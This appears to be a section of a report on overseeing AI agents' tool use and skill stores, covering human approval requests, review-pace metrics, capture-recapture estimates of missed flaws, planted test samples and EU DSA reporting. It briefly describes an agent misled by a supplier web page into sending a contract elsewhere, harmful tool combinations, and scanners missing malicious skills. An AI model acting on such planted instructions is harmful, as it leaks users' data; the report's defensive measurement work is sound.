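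A person who is shown every earlier step still has a lot to work out. At the fortieth call in a task, 39 earlier calls might matter, and the 40 calls form 780 pairs.

Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of request on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Every volunteer judged six harmful and six harmless requests.

| What the request showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
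|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact inputs to the tool | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Inputs, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the combined effect also seemed to help, but the study was too small to rule out that this was due to chance.

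For the leaked contract, a useful request would name the file and the destination, state that the address came from the supplier's web page, and repeat that the user had asked only for a price comparison. OpenAI's guide recommends showing the effect, the affected resource and the destination. Hossain and colleagues add that the request should take its details from a trusted record of the agent's actions, link to the evidence and clearly mark anything missing. The agent's own description could be wrong, especially if an attacker has misled it.

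Producing such a request takes a program that automatically tracks where data came from, and that program can also block many harmful actions without asking anyone. In a separate test of the researchers' program, which involved 120 attacks on one agent, blocking the actions it flagged or could not assess cut harmful actions from 52 to 6. The researchers suggest sending the cases it can't assess to a person and stating what evidence is missing.

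Volunteers still had difficulty with long chains, even with the clearer requests. When the harm depended on links across several steps, they approved seven of 30 harmful requests whether they saw the combined effect or the full log. Half of the requests in the study were harmful, so the volunteers had reason to stay alert. Someone who sees one harmful request among a thousand would probably miss more.

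## Measuring whether review keeps pace

People who approve a harmful request and reviewers who let a harmful tool into a store often never learn of their mistake. A review programme can therefore fall behind while its records look good. Detecting this requires measures that get worse when checking lags behind installation, and an estimate of undetected problems.

### Why rejection counts are hard to interpret

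Suppose a store receives 1,000 harmful submissions in a year and its reviewers catch 90% of them, rejecting 900 and missing 100. The next year attackers submit 2,000, and the overworked reviewers catch only 60%, rejecting 1,200 and missing 800. Rejections have risen by a third, but eight times as many harmful items reach users.

Real counts also rise and fall with the attacks. PyPI removed 65 projects in 2019, about 500 in 2020, 27,000 in 2021 and 12,000 in 2022, according to PyPI's *Inbound Malware Volume Report* (2023). Most of the 2021 removals involved dependency confusion, in which an attacker gives a public package the same name as a company's private one.

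Counts of malicious packages also vary by the company doing the counting. For 2025, SC Media's *Open source malware surges in 2025* (2026) gives the security company Sonatype's count of over 454,600 new malicious packages, while Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026) gives a rival company's count of just over 10,000. A single account uploaded more than 150,000 packages within days, so the total could change greatly depending on how copies are counted.

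Overturned decisions can help explain a rise in rejections. Davy reports in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in late 2024, to 66.6 million in a quarter. The number of appeals stayed level but successful appeals more than doubled, so at least part of the increase came from posts that Meta should have left alone. In tool review, appeals reveal only wrongful rejections, because nobody appeals the approval of a harmful tool.

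### Five measures of pace

| Measure | Formula | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the backlog | Time since submission for each item still waiting, given as a median and a maximum | Submission and decision times |
| Share of installed pairs checked | Installed copies of checked pairs ÷ installed copies of all pairs | The tools in each installation, and a record of pair checks |
| Share of running versions reviewed | Running copies of reviewed versions ÷ all running copies | The version or hash of each running copy |
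| Time to removal, weighted by installations | Sum of (installations × hours available) ÷ sum of installations, over all harmful versions | Upload and removal times, and installations of each harmful version |
| Share that outsiders found first | Harmful items that outsiders reported first ÷ all confirmed harmful items | The source and time of the first report on each item |

The age of the backlog gives an earlier warning than the average time to a decision, because the average leaves out everything still in the queue. Apple took a median of 15 days to decide EU complaints in the first half of 2025, but it calculated this from completed decisions only, and 334 of the 1,337 complaints (25%) were still pending. A store can make its backlog look younger by approving old items unread or by restarting the clock whenever an author resubmits. PyPI cleared a nine-month backlog of disputes over project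 names in 2025 and reports an average of less than a week, but that is the time until someone first sorts a request, not until it is decided.

The share of installed pairs checked is the only one of the five measures that directly measures combination review. Each pair counts once for every installation that contains both tools, so common pairs count more. Large installations also count more, because an agent with 50 tools contributes 1,225 pairs, about as many as 27 agents with ten tools each. A store should therefore also report the share for a typical installation. Comparing two tools' labels shouldn't count the same as testing an agent that runs both tools, so each kind of check needs its own percentage. A pair should no longer count as checked once either tool changes. Because the measure covers only pairs, a score of 100% would not show that chains of three tools had been checked.

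If reviewers read new listings but not updates, they cover little of what people run. Apple reports that App Store customers download about 930 million apps for the first time each week and receive about 46.6 billion automatic updates, or roughly 50 updates per download. The share of running versions that have been reviewed can fall very quickly. PyPI estimated from downloads during the attack on litellm that 40% to 50% of that package's installations fetched whatever version was newest. The share can also be misleadingly high, since it reaches 100% if nobody ever updates, even when the reviewed versions have known faults. MCP servers that run on their authors' machines should count as unreviewed because their code can change without reviewers seeing it.

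Weighting the time to removal by installations prevents fast removals of obscure tools from hiding slow removals of popular ones. Suppose a store removes 99 harmful tools with ten installations each after one hour, and another with 100,000 installations after ten days. The median time to removal is one hour, but the weighted average is 9.9 days. The store should also publish the number of installations, since even a short exposure can reach many people, as it did with litellm. In the same series of attacks, malicious versions of another package, telnyx, stayed up for 3 hours 42 minutes.

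Stores have to agree on when to stop measuring response time. PyPI stops at quarantine, which blocks installation while someone investigates. PyPI (2024) explains that outright removal is disruptive and practically irrevocable, so administrators have reason to hesitate.

Less obviously, the weighted average can make good work look bad. If reviewers discover a backdoor that has been in a popular plugin for eight months, the average jumps, even though the store is now safer. Grouping items by month of publication avoids this, but then the latest months always look good because nobody has found all the problems in those items yet.

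The meaning of the share that outsiders found first depends on how the store works. PyPI relies on outsiders by design, and they were first to report both litellm and telnyx, so a high share there is not a sign of decline. A sudden rise would be more worrying at a store that does its own searching. A fall can also be bad news if researchers have stopped looking. The share also depends on what the denominator includes. In the first half of 2025, Apple acted on 496 notices from outsiders in the EU and removed 48,205 apps on its own initiative, which puts the outsiders' share at about 1%. But about 37,400 of Apple's removals were of outdated apps, and excluding them raises the share to about 4%.

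### Estimating what every reviewer missed

All of these measures leave out harm that nobody has found. Two independent checks of the same items let reviewers estimate the amount. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking some fish, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch.

Suppose one check finds *a* problems, another finds *b*, and *m* appear on both lists. Let *N* be the unknown total number of problems. If the checks are independent, the share of the second check's problems that the first also finds, *m*/*b*, should equal the share of all problems that the first finds, *a*/*N*. Setting them equal gives *N* ≈ *ab*/*m*.

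Zha and colleagues compared SCAN-MCP, their scanner for tool chains, with other methods on 100 servers and published the overlaps needed for this estimate. SCAN-MCP had 105 confirmed single-tool findings and AI-Infra-Guard had 70, with 27 in common. The estimated total is 105 × 70 ÷ 27, or about 272 problems. Together the two methods found 148, so both would have missed about 124.

| Method compared with SCAN-MCP | Its confirmed findings | Shared with SCAN-MCP | Total for the two methods | Estimated number of problems | SCAN-MCP's implied recall |
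|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 27 | 22 | 110 | 129 | 81% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 70 | 27 | 148 | 272 | 39% |
| Language model reading the raw project | 58 | 14 | 149 | 435 | 24% |

Every row covers the same servers, so there is only one true total, and the three estimates cannot all be right. They went wrong because the methods are not all independent of SCAN-MCP. If they were, SCAN-MCP would have caught about the same share of each method's findings. The last column shows that it caught 81% of Semgrep's and 24% of the language model's, a gap far too wide to be chance.

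Two checks that find the same easy problems make the estimate too low. If there are 200 problems, half easy and half hard, and each check catches 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, then each finds 100 problems, they share 82, and the formula gives 122. Checks with opposite strengths make the estimate too high. If one catches 90% of the first hundred problems and 10% of the second, and the other does the opposite, each still finds 100, but they share only 18 and the formula gives 556.

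The Semgrep estimate of 129 problems is certainly too low, because SCAN-MCP and the language model together confirmed 149. Semgrep looks for calls to dangerous functions, and SCAN-MCP's filters favour findings that match known patterns of this kind, so the two tools probably find problems in similar code.

The estimate of 435 may be too high, though nobody can confirm this from the published figures. SCAN-MCP and the language model's test used the same underlying model, so their small overlap is surprising. SCAN-MCP supplies that model with selected code and discards poorly supported findings, so the two methods may find different problems. Matching errors could also explain part of the small overlap. If the researchers counted three matching pairs of findings as separate, the overlap would rise from 14 to 17 and the estimate would fall to 358.

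The formula badly underestimates the number of tool chains. SCAN-MCP confirmed 19 chains, and the language model confirmed six of the same 19. The formula therefore estimates a total of 19 × 6 ÷ 6 = 19, which would mean SCAN-MCP missed none. But SCAN-MCP confirmed 27 chains when it ran without its filters.

A review programme can still use the method if it gives the same random sample to two reviewers who work differently and cannot see each other's results. It should count only confirmed problems, because false alarms rarely overlap and so inflate the estimated total. Estimating each kind of problem separately reduces the error from mixing problems that are easy to find with ones that are hard to find. Whatever the formula gives, the true total is at least the number of distinct problems the two reviewers found between them.

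### Planting harmless test samples

A programme can measure recall more directly by planting problems that only the testers know about. If they plant 100 problems and reviewers catch 90, recall on those problems is 90%. Zha and colleagues suggest a synthetic benchmark with labelled cases for the same purpose.

A planted skill might read a dummy password file and send it to an address that the testers own, while a planted pair splits those actions between two tools. For example, testers could add a file reader and a web client to a test installation with 48 ordinary tools, give the file reader access to a dummy contract, and see whether the check flags that pair among the 1,225 possible pairs. Both tools should pass single-item review, or the test won't show whether the check can detect a risky combination. The testers also need similar but safe pairs, such as the same file reader with a web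 client restricted to approved addresses. Without these, a check that flagged every pair would get a perfect score.

Planted samples can also show which step of a check fails. Yang and colleagues found that some skill scanners missed malicious skills because they had no rule that matched the attack. Others detected the attack but rated it too mild to block, or discarded the finding in a later review step. Writing more rules would help only in the first case.

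Small tests give only a rough estimate of recall. If a review process catches 18 of 20 samples, its true recall could be between about 68% and 99%. If it catches 90 of 100, the range narrows to about 82% to 95%. Variety matters as much as number, because 100 samples built from five templates are closer to five tests than to a hundred. Yang and colleagues noted that many synthetic skills repeat a limited set of attacks. Real attackers invent new ones, so recall on planted samples is probably higher than recall in the store.

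Testers need permission and strict limits. In June 2026, a security firm's harmless test skill reached agents whose owners had presumably not agreed to take part. The store's management should approve each test in writing and tell reviewers that tests happen, though not when. Someone outside the review team should keep a list of the planted files' hashes and stop those files from being published even if reviewers approve them. The files should contain only dummy data, contact only the testers' own machines and stop working after a fixed date. Managers should not use the results to punish individual reviewers, because they would soon learn to flag everything.

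Zha and colleagues followed similar limits. They isolated their test attacks, analysed only local copies of public code, and did not probe servers in use. Outsiders who plant samples in a store without asking also take up its staff's time, which is a serious burden for a team as small as PyPI's.

### What stores publish

| Store | Published information | Related measure |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's App Store | Median of 4 days from an EU notice to action, first half of 2025 | Time to removal |
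| Apple's App Store | 259.8 million downloads of apps it removed, first half of 2026 | Installations before removal |
| Google Play | Timings for app review | Age of the backlog |
| Firefox extensions | Monthly report on review queues, which Mozilla ended in 2017 | Age of the backlog |
| PyPI | Share of malware reports handled within 4 and 24 hours, and timelines of some attacks | Time to removal |
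| ClawHub | Scan results for individual skills | Share of versions reviewed |

None of these figures covers combinations. The download total, which PPC Land reports from Apple's August 2026 filing, comes closest to measuring harm weighted by installations. It probably overstates the harm, since Apple also removes apps because they are outdated. In commitments published by the UK government, Google promises to be open about the speed of its reviews, but speed alone doesn't show how much reviewers miss.

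Because ClawHub is open, outsiders can do some of the measuring. Of the 85,130 skills that Yang and colleagues crawled, 84,560 had usable results from NVIDIA's scanner and 83,473 from Tencent's. NVIDIA's scanner reported a high-risk finding or worse for 50.4% of skills, and Tencent's did for 28.0%. These flags are unconfirmed, so the two-reviewer formula would mostly measure false alarms if applied to them. SkillsMP and skills.rest run no scanner that could supply such results.

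### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to publish reports on how they moderate content that is illegal or breaks their own terms. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report every six months, and others once a year. Small companies are exempt from the general reporting duty unless their platform reaches the 45 million threshold, so a new skill store may not have to report. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets a common template and gives platforms two months after each reporting period to publish.

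| Subject | What the template requires |
|---|---|
| Notices | Number received, and median hours from receipt to action |
| The platform's own action | Number of measures, by type of violation and restriction, and how many followed purely automatic detection |
| Automated moderation | Accuracy, precision (the share of removals that were correct) and recall |
| Exposure | A measure such as the share of views that went to violating content and, where applicable, its average reach before action |
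| Complaints | Number, median time to a decision, and decisions reversed |
| Staff, for the largest platforms | Number of moderators, by language |

Response time starts when somebody complains. A harmful tool could be available for a year and still count as a one-hour response if the store removed it an hour after the first notice. Platforms may also leave out notices they decided not to act on. The template has no field for the age of the review backlog, the share of versions reviewed or the number of combinations checked. Combinations also hardly fit the law's categories, since the file reader and the web client are both legal and neither breaks a store's terms.

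Davy argues that the DSA mostly collects counts of what platforms do, when regulators need judgements of whether those actions were right. Davy makes one exception, for the accuracy of automated moderation, but considers the information published so far essentially meaningless. This is a little harsh on the template, which requires precision, recall and a measure of exposure. But the requirement achieves little if companies can decline to answer. PPC Land reports that Apple gives no accuracy, precision or recall for its automated tools, on the grounds that people make the final decisions. That is a weak reason, because people can judge only the cases that reach them. Automated detection came before 62.6% of Apple's 11.8 million measures in the first half of 2026, so anything those tools miss may never reach a person.

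Outside checks on the reports are limited. Google (2025) publishes an independent audit of Google Play's compliance with the DSA. The European Commission can compare platforms' reports with its database of moderation decisions, which should expose inconsistent totals. But neither the reports nor the database can include a harmful app that nobody has noticed.

A separate EU law, the Platform-to-Business Regulation, requires platforms to report annually on complaints from businesses that sell through them. The reports cover the number and types of complaint, the average time to process them and their outcomes. Apple's *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system* lists 48 complaints in the year to July 12, 2025, processed in an average of 3.96 days. All of them came from developers whose apps or accounts Apple had restricted, so they provide no evidence about harmful apps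 that Apple approved.
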